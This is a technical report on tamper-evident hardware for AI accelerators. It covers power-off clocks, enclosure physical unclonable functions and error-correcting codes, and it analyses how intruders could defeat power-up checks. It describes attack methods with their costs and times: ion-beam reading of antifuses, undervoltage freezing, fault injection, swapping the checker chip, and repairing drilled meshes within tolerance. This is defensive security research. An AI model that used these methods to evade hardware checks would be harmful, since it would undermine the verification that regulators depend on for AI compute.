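TARDIS uses SRAM, the fast working memory on a processor. When the chip starts, software sets a block of memory cells to 1. After the power fails, the supply voltage drains away and the cells gradually lose their values. At the next start, about half of the fully decayed cells read 0, so the proportion of zeros shows how far the decay has gone.

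The method gives a precise estimate only while the memory is decaying. On a small microcontroller at 26°C with a 10-microfarad capacitor, Rahmati and colleagues saw no decay before 175 seconds and complete decay by 225 seconds. Outside that window, the method could show only whether the outage had been shorter or longer. Without the capacitor, the memory decayed completely in about two seconds. They calculated that with a capacitor a thousand times larger, the first cell would change after about 40 hours. They expected larger memories to drain a capacitor faster, so these times would probably be shorter on an accelerator, which has far more memory than the microcontroller's 256 bytes. Hester, Tobias and Rahmati later described SRAM and capacitor clocks that keep time through power failures of up to 45 seconds.

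These clocks are very sensitive to temperature. Warming the microcontroller from 28°C to 50°C shortened the decay by about 80%. The software can correct for the temperature it measures at start-up, but an attacker could heat or cool the chip during the outage and return it to its original temperature before start-up. An attacker could also hold the supply voltage just high enough to stop the decay without starting the chip. Rahmati and colleagues thought this would be difficult on a wireless tag, but it would be easier for an owner who controls an accelerator's power supply.

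Maruszewski, Duffee and colleagues (2026), in *Magnetic Tunnel Junctions for Timekeeping in Intermittent Computing Systems*, replace the SRAM with magnetic memory cells that are deliberately bad at holding their state. A controller sets all the cells the same way just before the power fails, and heat then flips them at random. The average time before a cell flips is

τ = τ₀ exp(E / kT),

where τ₀ is a constant, E is the energy barrier between the cell's two states, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Individual flips are unpredictable, but the resistance of a large array changes smoothly. In simulation, the clock measured outages of up to 938 seconds with an average error within 10%. The researchers checked their model of the array against 21 real devices.

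They say the range could be much longer, and the formula supports this. Going from their 72-second cells to 30-day cells multiplies τ by 36,000, which takes a barrier only about 10.5 kT higher. But the higher barrier makes the clock more sensitive to temperature. If τ₀ is about a nanosecond, a common assumption, a warehouse 10 degrees warmer than expected would make the 30-day cells flip about three times as fast. A temperature reading at power-up can't correct for that, because it doesn't show how warm the warehouse was.

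Fowler-Nordheim timers have run for much longer. They store charge on a floating gate, and electrons cross its thin insulation by quantum tunnelling. Mehta, Aono and Chakrabartty calculate that a change of one volt per day on a small on-chip capacitor takes a current of only about 10 attoamperes, roughly 60 electrons a second. As the voltage drops, the barrier becomes harder to cross and the leak slows down. The voltage follows

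V(t) = k₂ / ln(k₁t + k₀) + k₃,

where the four constants depend on the device, its temperature and its starting charge. Zhou, Kondapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Desynchronization of Self-Powered FN Tunneling Timers for Trust Verification*, report reliable operation for more than three years. Rahman, Zhou and Chakrabartty (2021), in *SPoTKD*, say that a software model can track these timers to within about 0.5% for over a year.

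The timer's voltage hardly changes late in its life, so a small error in reading the voltage can become a large error in the estimated time. With the constants that Mehta, Zhou and colleagues fitted to their timer, a 0.5% voltage error after a year would mean an error of roughly 13% in elapsed time, or nearly seven weeks. This is only a rough extrapolation from a three-day experiment.

All of these clocks measure how long it has been since someone set them. To date an intrusion, a clock also needs a sensor that records its value at that moment. Mehta, Zhou and colleagues did this with a second floating gate. A mechanical sensor supplies a pulse of energy that pushes charge onto it, and the timer's voltage controls how much. A longer pulse also pushes more charge, so they added a reference circuit with a constant control voltage. Dividing the two results cancels the pulse length:

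ΔV(timer) / ΔV(reference) = exp[(V(t) − V(ref)) / V₀].

V(t) is the timer's voltage at the moment of the event and gives its date, and V₀ is a constant of the circuit. The average error was 4.5% over about three and a half days. At that rate, the estimated time of an event two days into a journey would be off by about two hours. An earlier chip, in *A CMOS Timer-Injector Integrated Circuit for Self-Powered Sensing of Time-of-Occurrence* (2018), had an average error of 6.9% and could date only events of known length.

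| Clock | Time span | Error | Basis | Can it date an intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM, 10 µF capacitor | 175 to 225 seconds | Not stated as a percentage | Microcontroller at 26°C | No |
| SRAM, 10,000 µF capacitor | First change after about 40 hours | Not stated | Calculation from measured voltages | No |
| Magnetic memory array | Up to 938 seconds | Within 10% on average | Simulation | No |
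| Fowler-Nordheim timer alone | 100 hours | Under 1% | Chip compared with a software clock | No |
| Fowler-Nordheim timer with event recorder | About 3.5 days | 4.5% on average | Bench test with artificial sensor pulses | Yes, if the sensor reacts to it |

The dating experiment is not yet ready for use in shipping. The researchers connected separate chips with wires and used a signal generator instead of a real sensor. They also read the circuits before and after every pulse. Nobody would do that in transit, so several knocks would add up to one misleading total. Someone who reaches the programming circuit could also recharge the timer and set a new starting time.

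Rahman and colleagues say that probing a timer or peeling away chip layers would disturb the timer's charge, so the timer would no longer match its software model. If so, the timer would also be a tamper sensor. They demonstrated the effect by coupling an outside energy source into two timers. This is good evidence that interference can leave a trace, but not that physical intrusion always does.

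### Which events leave a trace?

| Event | Likely trace | Can an intruder repair or hide it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid removed | Torn glue, disturbed heat-conducting layer | Often, with fresh materials, unless the maker recorded a unique pattern | Consumer processors; theory for accelerators |
| Hole drilled | A hole, possibly cracks or cut conductors | Filler hides the hole; bridging a fine conductor is harder | Security enclosures and other chips |
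| Package desoldered | New solder joints, residue, a tripped thermal fuse if fitted | Cleaning and new solder hide much of it; a fuse inside the package is harder to replace | General electronics repair; theory for the fuse |
| X-ray imaging | Errors in sensitive flash memory | Yes, with shielding, a filter or rewritten flash | Flash and on-package DRAM |
| Part swapped | New joints, or an identity that doesn't match factory records | Joints can look authentic; a copied identity defeats the records | Other chips; theory for accelerators |
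| Chip powered by a third party | Slower transistors, and any saved usage counts | Wear is hard to reverse, but a short run may leave too little to measure | Sensors for recycled chips; theory for accelerators |

None of this evidence comes from tests on AI accelerators. X-ray imaging with a good filter leaves no known trace in current packages, and neither does a brief powered session that avoids the chip's logs. Carefully reading the board's flash, or rewriting it and later restoring the original contents, also leaves no obvious trace.

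Ordinary handling can leave many of the same marks. A repair technician replaces solder and heat-conducting material, a forklift trips a shock indicator, and a customs scanner exposes the package to radiation. Suppose rough handling trips the indicator on 2% of crates and an intruder opens one crate in 10,000 (both figures are illustrative). Investigators would then have to examine about 200 false alarms for every real intrusion. They could narrow the search considerably by looking for two marks that ordinary handling rarely leaves together, such as signs of light exposure under the lid and torn glue, although an authorised repair could produce both.

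## How does a device check itself when power returns?

Some researchers have built mesh enclosures that need no battery because the device checks them only when power returns. A circuit inside measures tiny irregularities in the mesh, which differ between copies, and computes a cryptographic key from them. If someone has damaged the mesh badly enough, the circuit computes the wrong key and the device can't decrypt the data it needs.

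An object that supplies a key in this way is called a physical unclonable function, or PUF. "Unclonable" means that even the manufacturer can't deliberately make a second one with the same irregularities. Many chips have a PUF in their silicon, but Immler and colleagues point out that such a PUF typically can't show whether someone tampered with the rest of the system while the power was off. A PUF in the enclosure can, because the enclosure surrounds the parts it protects.

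### The start-up sequence

In 2019 Immler and colleagues built a cover of this kind from ordinary flexible circuit board. It is 14 centimetres square and a quarter of a millimetre thick. Two layers of copper tracks cross, with 16 electrodes on each layer, and each crossing acts as a small capacitor. Etching leaves the track edges slightly rough, so the capacitances vary a little at random.

The manufacturer measures these capacitances for the first time after assembling the device, a step known as enrolment. The device derives a key from them, encrypts its sensitive data with the key, and saves the encrypted data in non-volatile memory. It also saves some helper data for dealing with noise later, but it does not save the key. Whenever power returns, the device goes through these steps:

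1. A microcontroller inside the enclosure starts two "heartbeat" signals, and the main processor synchronises with them. If a heartbeat later stops, the processor erases its secrets.
2. The microcontroller tests every electrode for breaks and short circuits.
3. It measures the capacitances. Taking ten readings of each and averaging them takes 384 milliseconds.
4. It corrects for temperature and noise with the helper data, and computes the key.
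5. It decrypts the firmware or other secrets. The main processor never receives the key itself, only the decrypted data.
6. On an accelerator, the decrypted secrets could include the device key, and the chip could then sign an attestation for a distant party.

The microcontroller keeps measuring the mesh while the device runs. It compares each reading with the first one after power-up to detect slow changes, and with the previous one to detect sudden changes. It also repeats the test for breaks and short circuits. If any of these tests fails, the device erases the decrypted secrets.

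The prototype's measuring circuit needs outside power because it draws 175 milliamperes, about 5,000 times the average current that one of IBM's coin cells could supply for three years.

A valid signature from such a device means much the same as one from the IBM card, where an intrusion would have erased the key. With an enclosure PUF, the signature shows that the enclosure's measurements are still nearly the same as they were at the factory. But the IBM card reacts to an intrusion as it happens, while an enclosure PUF can react only to the damage that remains when power returns.

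### Turning noisy readings into an exact key

Every bit of a cryptographic key has to be correct, but no two measurements of the same capacitance are identical. The useful random variation is also tiny. In the 2019 cover, it is at most 0.132 picofarads either way on a capacitance of about 50 picofarads, or less than 0.3%.

To isolate this variation, the circuit drives two neighbouring electrodes with opposite sine waves and measures the current in an electrode that crosses both. If the two capacitances are C and C + ΔC, the current is

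I = jωV · C − jωV · (C + ΔC) = −jωV · ΔC,

where V is the amplitude of the sine wave, ω is its angular frequency, and j marks a shift of a quarter of a cycle. The large common part, C, cancels out. The 16 driven electrodes form 8 pairs, and each pair crosses 16 others, so the cover gives 8 × 16 = 128 measurements. Each of these measured differences is one cell of the PUF.

The circuit reports each difference as a number of points between −10,000 and +10,000. Immler and colleagues divide this scale into 40 intervals and use only the number of the interval. The width of an interval is a compromise, since narrow intervals yield more secret information but noise pushes readings out of them more often. After averaging, the noise has a standard deviation of 39 points, and the researchers allow another 130 points for temperature drift. They set the width at

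2 × 3.29 × 39 + 2 × 130 ≈ 517 points,

which they round to about 500. The factor 3.29 means that noise alone pushes a reading out of its interval about once in a thousand measurements.

This works only if the reading starts in the middle of its interval, so the first piece of helper data is an offset that moves it there. Suppose a cell reads 1,980 points at the factory, near the top of the interval from 1,500 to 2,000. The middle is 1,750, so the device saves an offset of 230. At a later start-up the cell reads 2,030, which is in the next interval up. Subtracting the offset gives 1,800, which is in the original interval. An intruder who steals the offset learns where the factory reading was within its interval, but very little about which of the 40 intervals it was in.

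At one error per thousand measurements, the chance of at least one error across 128 cells is about 12%. A single error would make the whole key wrong, so the device also needs an error-correcting code. In *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) use fuzzy commitment, a method that works with any such code.

The simplest code repeats each bit. Suppose the secret bit is 1, which the code turns into 11111, and the enclosure's measurement at the factory is 10110. The device compares the two strings position by position, writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and saves the result, 01001, as helper data. At a later start-up, noise has changed one bit of the measurement, making it 10010. The device compares this with the helper data in the same way and gets 11011. Most of these bits are 1, so it recovers the secret bit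 as 1. A thief with only the helper data can work out that the factory measurement was 10110 if the secret bit is 1, or 01001 if it is 0. This reveals nothing about the secret bit as long as the measured bits are random.

Practical codes protect many secret bits together and waste less of the measurement. The manufacturer can also choose a new random secret for the same enclosure at any time. *FORTRESS* (2021) describes a complete HSM with an enclosure PUF and its own sensor chip. The design includes a plan for shipping and this kind of re-enrolment, which could follow transport, for example. Re-enrolment needs strict control because it would give a damaged enclosure a new, valid key. The device should probably allow it only after recovering the old secret.

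### Why derive a key instead of comparing readings?

A designer could save the factory readings, compare them with new ones at each start-up, and release a stored key if they match. This would detect the same damage, but the key is in memory while the device is off, so an intruder who can read the memory doesn't need to pass the check. The check also ends in a single yes or no, which an intruder might be able to force, for example by disturbing the supply voltage when the processor acts on the result. Someone who can rewrite the memory could also replace the factory readings with those of the damaged enclosure.

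A device that derives its key from measurements of its mesh stores only encrypted data and helper data while unpowered. The rest of the information needed to derive the key exists only in the mesh. An intruder would gain nothing by skipping the check, because the key cannot be derived without the right measurements.

Reading the mesh from outside seems difficult. Immler and colleagues took two- and three-dimensional X-ray images of a cover, which showed the tracks clearly through the copper shield but not the roughness that determines the capacitances. An intruder could try to connect a probe to the electrodes instead, but even a very good probe adds more than 20 femtofarads, and the standard deviation of the capacitance differences is only about 30 femtofarads. The intruder would also have to remove parts of the shield and connect all the unused electrodes properly, which would disturb the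 measurement further.

### Drilling through the covers

The 2019 cover followed B-TREPID, a 2018 envelope that wraps around the whole circuit board. According to Garb and colleagues, the envelope measures 18.5 by 9 centimetres, also has 128 cells, and can supply at most an estimated 560 bits of secret information. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide cuts two of its electrodes and destroys about 80 of those bits. The envelope needed a customised manufacturing process, so Immler and colleagues switched to standard circuit-board technology for the cover.

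They measured 115 covers and drilled through several. Their target was again a 0.3-millimetre hole, which has to cut at least one electrode on each layer because the tracks and gaps are only 0.1 millimetres wide. They expect a 0.2-millimetre hole to break at least one electrode too, but a 0.1-millimetre hole may miss them all. A 0.3-millimetre drill reaches only about 4.5 millimetres deep, and the circuit board is 7.4 millimetres below the cover's surface, so a practical attack would probably need a wider hole.

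| Hole | Repair | Cells with a wrong value, out of 128 | Secret information destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm, near the start of an electrode | None | 127 | Nearly all |
| 0.3 mm, in the middle of an electrode | None | 47 | At least 80 bits |
| 5 mm | Four electrodes rejoined with thin copper wire | 18 | 62 bits |
| 0.3 mm | Two electrodes rejoined | 8 | About 28 bits |

The last column uses the researchers' cautious estimate of 3.46 bits per cell (the 28 bits are calculated here from that estimate). The column matters because an intruder who obtained the surviving measurements could try to guess the rest. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every combination of 80 bits would take about 38,000 years, compared with 53 days for 62 bits and less than a thousandth of a second for 28 bits.

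The test for broken electrodes alone would have caught the unrepaired holes, and the researchers had to switch it off to study the effect on the key. The repaired holes are more worrying, although the 5-millimetre attack was easier than a real one because Immler and colleagues opened the target chip in advance, left out the heatsink, and rejoined the inner electrodes before fitting the cover. They also know of no way to attack the electronics through a single 0.3-millimetre hole.

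Both repaired covers still failed another test, which checks that each full capacitance (the 50 picofarads, rather than the small difference) is within 15% of the average. But this test gives a yes-or-no result that an intruder might bypass, a weakness that a derived key is supposed to avoid. For the smallest repaired hole, the protection depends largely on an intruder being unable to bypass the test.

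### Heat, damp and age

The covers' tolerance of heat is less clear. Immler and colleagues tested three covers between −20°C and +60°C. In the group of cells they present in detail, the readings drifted by less than 130 points after correction, and they report that temperature typically gave fewer than five cells a wrong value. Garb and colleagues analysed data from the same tests and, even after a similar correction, found changes of up to 1,500 points at 60°C, with most cells within 700. A shift of more than about 250 points puts a cell in the wrong interval, so Garb and colleagues' results suggest that many cells could fail at 60°C. The 130-point figure comes from a single pair of driven electrodes, which may explain much of the difference. Garb and colleagues designed their error correction for a narrower range, from 5°C to 35°C.

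This range may suit an accelerator that has been off for a long time, because the package and its enclosure will have cooled to room temperature. A server that restarts a minute after running at full load will be much hotter. Monitoring during operation would also have to allow for the chip warming by tens of degrees and still detect a slow attack.

Storage seems to do the covers little harm. Immler and colleagues repeatedly heated covers to 110°C in dry air, then kept them at 90°C in very humid air. Most readings were still within 30 points of their original values afterwards. The exceptions were in the flaps at the edges, which were not fixed in place as they would be in a finished product. Transport would add vibration to the heat and humidity.

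Extreme cold permanently disables an IBM card. An enclosure that produces a wrong key when cold, however, should produce the right one again after it warms up, unless the device is designed to erase its encrypted data after a failed start.

### How much damage does error correction forgive?

The code that corrects noise also corrects some of the damage from an intrusion. A simplified enclosure shows the problem. Suppose it gives 128 bits, each with a 2% chance of being wrong at any start-up, and the code can correct up to ten errors. On average there will be 2.56 errors. The device rejects an intact enclosure if there are eleven or more, and the probability of that is

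P(X ≥ 11) = Σ C(128, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(128−k), summed from k = 11 to 128, ≈ 0.000058,

or about one start-up in 17,000. If an operator restarted 100,000 such devices at once, about six would fail for no good reason.

Suppose an intruder's damage permanently flips five bits. The device still starts unless noise adds at least six more errors, so it starts about 96% of the time. A stricter code detects more damage but rejects more intact enclosures.

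| Errors the code corrects | Intact enclosures rejected | Enclosures with five flipped bits accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.006% | 96% |
| 13 | 0.00003% | 99.9% |

The operator could let a device retry a failed check. With the ten-error code, two false rejections in a row would happen about three times in a billion, as long as the errors came from random noise. But retries also help an intruder. Damage that flips ten bits has about a 14% chance of passing on the first attempt, and about a three in four chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The designer therefore has to limit retries.

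Temperature makes the trade-off worse. An error-correcting code that has to work in both a cold warehouse and a hot server room needs spare capacity for the errors that cold and heat cause. Immler and colleagues expect an attacker to work at the temperature of the original enrolment, where temperature causes no errors and all the spare capacity is available to correct those caused by tampering.

The simplified enclosure also supplies too few bits. A standard code of almost the same length, 127 bits, that corrects ten errors can hold only a 64-bit secret. This is one reason to divide each reading into many intervals, so that each cell supplies several bits instead of one. The example's five flipped bits are also closer to the effect of a careful repair than to that of simple drilling, because an unrepaired 0.3-millimetre hole in the 2019 cover should change at least 23 of the 128 cells.

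### Codes designed with an intruder in mind

Ordinary codes treat errors from heat and from a drill the same way. Garb and colleagues instead used a wiretap code, which communication engineers developed to keep messages secret from an eavesdropper. It relies on the eavesdropper having a noisier line than the intended receiver. The receiver can decode the whole message, while the eavesdropper's extra errors hide most of it. Here, an intact enclosure acts as the receiver's line and a drilled one as the eavesdropper's.

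Garb and colleagues simulated 100,000 sets of readings, using the measured behaviour of the 2019 covers, and divided each cell's range into eight intervals, so that each cell gives three bits. The code combines the 128 cells into 128 positions, of which 102 were reliable enough to carry the secret, making it 306 bits long. An intruder who had drilled into the enclosure could still read 22 of these positions, so the code fills them with random data. The intruder would also have partial clues to some of the others. Garb and colleagues calculate that guessing the rest would be about as hard as guessing a 100-bit key.

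In the simulation, an intact enclosure at 20°C failed to produce its key about four times in a million. A more elaborate decoder that keeps eight candidate answers reduced this to about once in a million. Greater reliability meant less security, as in the simplified example. If the designer allowed each position to fail 5% of the time, 123 positions would be usable and the intruder would face 163 bits instead of 100, but the device would hardly ever start.

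In *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, Maringer and Hiller (2025) studied how well any code could perform. They aimed for 128-bit security, a common standard for cryptographic keys, and a failure rate between one in a million and one in a billion. For a practical case with three bits per cell, they proved that an enclosure needs at least 459 cells. They also showed that 1,400 cells are enough when a hole destroys 18% of the cells, or 36% in a second attack scenario. The 18% matches the 2019 cover, where a hole destroys at least 23 of 128 cells.

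The 2019 cover therefore has less than a third of the minimum number of cells. A second cover on the underside of the board would bring the total to 256, which is still too few. This doesn't contradict Garb and colleagues, who were aiming for 100 bits. But Maringer and Hiller also show that one existing implementation must either leak part of its secret through the helper data or be insecure in some other way. Their analysis considers only measurement noise, so accounting for temperature changes would probably raise the minimum number of cells.

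Designers could divide the same mesh into more cells. Each cell in the 2019 cover adds up the random variation of about 1,800 overlaps per electrode pair. With a quarter as many overlaps, the variation would be half as large, and each cell would supply one bit less if the noise stayed the same. Four times as many cells would still give more information overall, and 512 cells would be just above the minimum. But each hole would destroy about 9% of the cells instead of 18%, leaving the intruder with more of the secret.

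### Would this work for an accelerator?

Petrie and Aarne discuss enclosure PUFs as an option for accelerators. One of the three limitations they give is speed, because deriving the key might take seconds. This delay hardly matters at start-up, where the 2019 prototype needed only 0.4 seconds for its measurements, but they want a response within about a millisecond if a running device is attacked. An accelerator would therefore also need faster sensors. The prototype monitors continuously, which helps, but a complete set of measurements takes 38 milliseconds even without averaging.

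The key is also exposed while the device uses it. The key, or the measurements behind it, must pass along wires and through registers inside the chip, where an intruder might read them with very fine probes or a laser. Some PUFs can produce many different keys, but this doesn't help a device that needs the same key at every start to decrypt the same stored data. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach the wires that carry the key or measurements without first destroying the PUF. An intruder in a warehouse would then have to make an opening large enough for the tools, keep the mesh intact enough to give the right key, and supply the power.

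The third limitation is that an intruder may be able to restart a chip that a PUF has disabled. If the accelerator's firmware is encrypted with the enclosure's key, damaging the enclosure leaves the chip without usable firmware. But many accelerators run the same firmware, so an intruder could restart all of them with one unencrypted copy, and Petrie and Aarne note that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak one. Checking the manufacturer's signature wouldn't stop a genuine leaked copy that still carried it. Encrypting data specific to one chip, such as the settings that tune its circuits, would be somewhat better, though an intruder with the tuning procedure could work out the settings again.

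Encrypting the device key avoids this problem because every chip has a different key. A leaked firmware file doesn't contain the key, and a chip that has lost it can't sign a valid attestation, but the chip might still be able to compute. An enclosure PUF is therefore better suited to showing that a chip is no longer trustworthy than to stopping it from working.

Cooling may be the hardest part of adapting these enclosures to accelerators. The prototypes protected small circuit boards, and the 2019 cover's measuring circuit gave off 0.6 watts, while a Blackwell Ultra gives off up to 1,400 watts. Immler and colleagues left room for a heatsink under their cover but did not fit one for the drilling test. The enclosures are probably big enough, since a cover 14 centimetres square should fit over a single accelerator package.

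The existing cover could not go between the chip and its cooling plate. It contains about 129 micrometres of plastic and adhesive, which conduct heat at roughly 0.2 watts per metre per degree. If 1,400 watts flowed through it from two dies with a total area of about 17 square centimetres, the temperature difference across the plastic would be

(1,400 W ÷ 0.0017 m²) × 0.000129 m ÷ 0.2 W/(m·K) ≈ 530 degrees.

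Spreading the heat over four times the area would still leave a difference of more than 130 degrees. The cooling plate would have to be inside the enclosure, with coolant tubes passing through the mesh. Petrie and Aarne suggest protecting these openings with an extra layer that lets liquid through but blocks tools. Alternatively, coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the boundary.

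None of the experiments here tested an enclosure PUF around a working accelerator or at anything like an accelerator's heat output. Petrie and Aarne list a tamper-evident enclosure among the projects still to be done. O'Gara and colleagues, including Immler, also count robust tamper protection for AI hardware among the open challenges.

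## Which intrusions would a power-up check miss?

A power-up check catches an intrusion only if the intrusion leaves a change that the check can measure and someone later turns the device on. An intruder can often avoid one of these conditions when the package is unpowered, because no live sensor limits how long the work can take and the intruder decides whether the chip ever receives power again. A conference talk, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), starts from the premise that an adversary with enough time to image or modify a chip can extract its secrets. A freight handler might have one night to do this, while an owner storing spare accelerators has years.

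An intruder can get past the check in five main ways. They can copy the device key and discard the chip, repair the damage well enough to pass, replace or bypass the part that does the checking, move an untampered chip's identity to another device, or plant a change that does nothing until later.

### Copying the key and discarding the chip

A power-up check misses an intrusion if the chip is never started again. A remote verifier sees only signatures, and a copied key produces valid ones. Protection therefore depends on how hard it is to read the key from an unpowered chip.

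The best recent evidence concerns the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller that stores keys in antifuses. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* recounts that in 2024 the company offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a secret from that memory within a month. When nobody succeeded, the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries, all of which required physical access to the chip.

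In one entry, the security firm IOActive read the antifuses with a focused ion beam, a machine that chip engineers use to find faults. IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) puts the price of such a machine at several hundred thousand dollars, but notes that attackers could rent time on one at a university. A skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to prepare on test chips, then one or two days for each target.

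The result was incomplete, and Raspberry Pi says IOActive "(almost)" demonstrated the extraction. The memory cells come in pairs, and IOActive could tell only whether at least one cell in a pair was programmed. If the neighbouring cells are blank, this reveals the key. If they contain random data, about a quarter of the pairs reveal both bits and the rest leave three possibilities each. Storing every bit next to its opposite defeats the basic method, because all pairs then look alike. IOActive expects that further work with the ion beam could separate the paired cells, but had not tested this.

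Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, reject the industry's long-standing claim that antifuses are much harder to read than flash. *CRESS* (2026), a scoring scheme for hardware reverse engineering, still lists antifuses as a remedy for keys in unprotected memory, which an attacker can read with ordinary laboratory equipment. Antifuses do seem somewhat harder to read, since the attack uses an ion beam, but renting one is not much of an obstacle for a company that can afford a data centre full of accelerators.

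It is uncertain how far this applies to AI accelerators. The RP2350's antifuses use a 40-nanometre process, while AI accelerators use processes below 7 nanometres, according to Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Antifuse memory also exists at these smaller sizes. *A 16Kb Antifuse One-Time-Programmable Memory in 5nm High-K Metal-Gate FinFET CMOS* describes one that keeps its data for ten years at 125°C. Synopsys, which supplied the RP2350's antifuse block, advertises antifuse memory for 7 nanometres and below in *Achieving Reliable and Secure SoC Designs with Advanced OTP IP*. IOActive has not tested other process sizes or other suppliers' designs, but expects its technique to apply broadly. Smaller cells should make the work slower and more delicate, but not necessarily impossible.

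A battery doesn't necessarily make a stored key safer. In 2018, researchers extracted a decryption key from the battery-backed memory of a Xilinx FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture. The chip used a 20-nanometre process, and its main supply was off. The researchers developed the attack in hours rather than weeks, using a scanning laser, another fault-finding tool. An FPGA has no mesh around it, so nothing triggered an erasure. On an IBM card, the intruder would first have to get through the enclosure. The result matters more for designs that would add a battery-backed key than for today's accelerators, which probably don't have one. Smaller memory cells would make this attack harder too, because the wavelength of light limits how small a laser spot can get.

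A power-up check would also miss intrusions that hold a chip in a state between on and off, because the chip never restarts. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes an experiment on its Artix 7-series chips in which a very low supply voltage stopped the chip but preserved its data. The chip's voltage monitor was too slow to erase anything, and the attacker then had unlimited time to read the data. AMD considers any chip vulnerable if it has no effective response to low voltage. An accelerator's owner controls its power supply, so the owner could try this to read temporary keys that a normal shutdown would destroy.

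Chipmakers usually think of security as protecting the owner from outsiders, as AMD's response to another physical attack shows. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) places an attack through the back of the company's 7-series chips outside their threat model, and advises customers to keep systems closed except for authorised maintenance. That advice doesn't help a regulator who suspects the owner.

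The usefulness of a copied key depends on what the intruder wants to do. IOActive's method takes the chip apart, so an intruder gains a key but loses an accelerator. That is a poor option for a company that wants to train models in secret, but it may suit a thief. If a developer sends its model only to accelerators that attest to a protected state, the thief can use the key to sign a false attestation on an ordinary server and receive the model. An owner who wants to cheat a location check needs both the copied key and a working accelerator, which rules out methods that destroy the chip but not necessarily those that use a laser.

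If each chip has its own key, extracting one compromises only that chip's identity. IOActive says its result adds little risk for designs with per-device secrets but a great deal for designs in which many devices share one. A shared secret also makes the attack easier, because an attacker who breaks a chip while preparing it can try again on another that contains the same key. Designers can also avoid leaving a bare key in an idle chip by deriving the key from the enclosure or installing it after delivery.

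The keeper of a public register can also revoke a stolen key, so that verifiers stop accepting its signatures. But someone has to know that the key was stolen, and nobody can tell remotely whether a chip is in its box or on a laboratory bench. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that investigators can look into any that stop sending it. This could reveal an erased key or a missing chip, but an attacker who has copied the key can keep sending the signal.

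### Repairing the damage within tolerance

Sometimes a chip that has been tampered with starts and passes the check. A check that tolerates the effects of heat and ageing will also tolerate some damage, and a patient intruder can practise on other units until the repair is good enough to pass. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that accelerators can get hot enough to affect the calibration of tamper sensors, and they recommend prioritising a low rate of false alarms. Both concerns give designers a reason to make the check more tolerant.

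Recording how many corrections each device needs at startup would help reveal intrusions that the check misses. In the simplified 128-bit enclosure from the previous section, an intact unit needs about 2.6 corrections per start. A repaired unit with five permanently flipped bits needs about 7.4 and still usually passes. Over ten starts, though, an intact unit's average should typically differ from 2.6 by only about 0.5, so a steady 7.4 would stand out. The device would have to include the count in its signed reports, and the verifier would have to allow for temperature, which can also raise the count.

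Counting errors can't reveal an intrusion that avoids the measured parts, such as one through the lid of a package whose sensors cover only the substrate. The count also comes too late if the intruder has already copied the key. The verifier could then revoke the key, but the intruder may have been using it for months.

An intruder might also repair the damage done by a tamper response, such as antifuses that disable a breached accelerator. Petrie and colleagues leave open whether an automated ion beam could do this quickly. Petrie writes that the most common ion-beam tools are too coarse to edit circuits below 7 nanometres, but a state laboratory may have better ones.

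### Replacing or bypassing the checker

A power-up check is only as trustworthy as the part that runs it. Petrie and colleagues favour a separate checking chip, partly because outsiders could audit a small, open design more easily than a block inside a closed-source accelerator. They acknowledge that, with a separate chip, someone who intercepts the supply chain could obtain accelerators with no checker attached.

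Their remedy, which they mention only in a footnote, is to pair the chips cryptographically so that the accelerator can't operate without one particular checker. In a simple version, the compute die stores its checker's public key at the factory. At each start, the die sends the checker a random number and runs only if the checker signs it correctly. A substitute checker fails this test, even if it is a genuine part from another accelerator.

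The value of pairing depends on how it is implemented. Compute dies must not run until the factory has paired them, or an intruder could steal unpaired ones. Repair depots will sometimes have to replace a broken checker, so someone needs the authority to re-pair dies. If one signing key gives that authority for every accelerator, it becomes the kind of shared secret that per-device keys were meant to avoid.

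The pairing test also ends in a decision, and an intruder can try to disturb the circuit at that moment. A brief fault in the supply voltage, or a pulse of light or electromagnetic energy, can make a processor skip a step. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates five attacks of this kind that broke the start-up protection of Raspberry Pi's RP2350 chip despite dedicated countermeasures. Some allowed unverified firmware to run. Raspberry Pi says that the chip's fault detectors, at their most sensitive setting, can catch many voltage disturbances but miss enough to make attacks feasible with some effort. The company also lowered its estimate of the cost and complexity of laser attacks after a contest entrant built a working system on a limited budget.

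These attacks need a powered chip, so they happen at the end of an off period. The intruder can prepare the hardware while it is off and then interfere with the first start. A leading-edge accelerator is much more complicated than a microcontroller and may be better protected, but its power-up check has the same basic problem. Pairing would be stronger if the checker supplied data that the compute die needed to work, as an enclosure PUF does.

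Even a paired checker can receive false information. Petrie and Aarne note that it may be easier to send false information to a management card, which is not on the accelerator's main data path, than to a part that handles the data directly. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) similarly criticizes packages that rely on one central security die, because malicious dies can exploit what it can't monitor.

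The links between dies are another weak point. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* concerns FPGAs made of several dies in one package. The design treats these links as internal, so someone who takes the package apart and reaches them can read the device's configuration unencrypted. AMD believes its recommended mitigation prevents this. Accelerators also combine several dies, so a checker and a compute die should authenticate and encrypt what they send each other, even inside a sealed package.

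Putting the checker on the compute die avoids most of these problems. The factory then prints both with the same mask, so no one could divert compute dies that lack a checker. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding such changes to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years.

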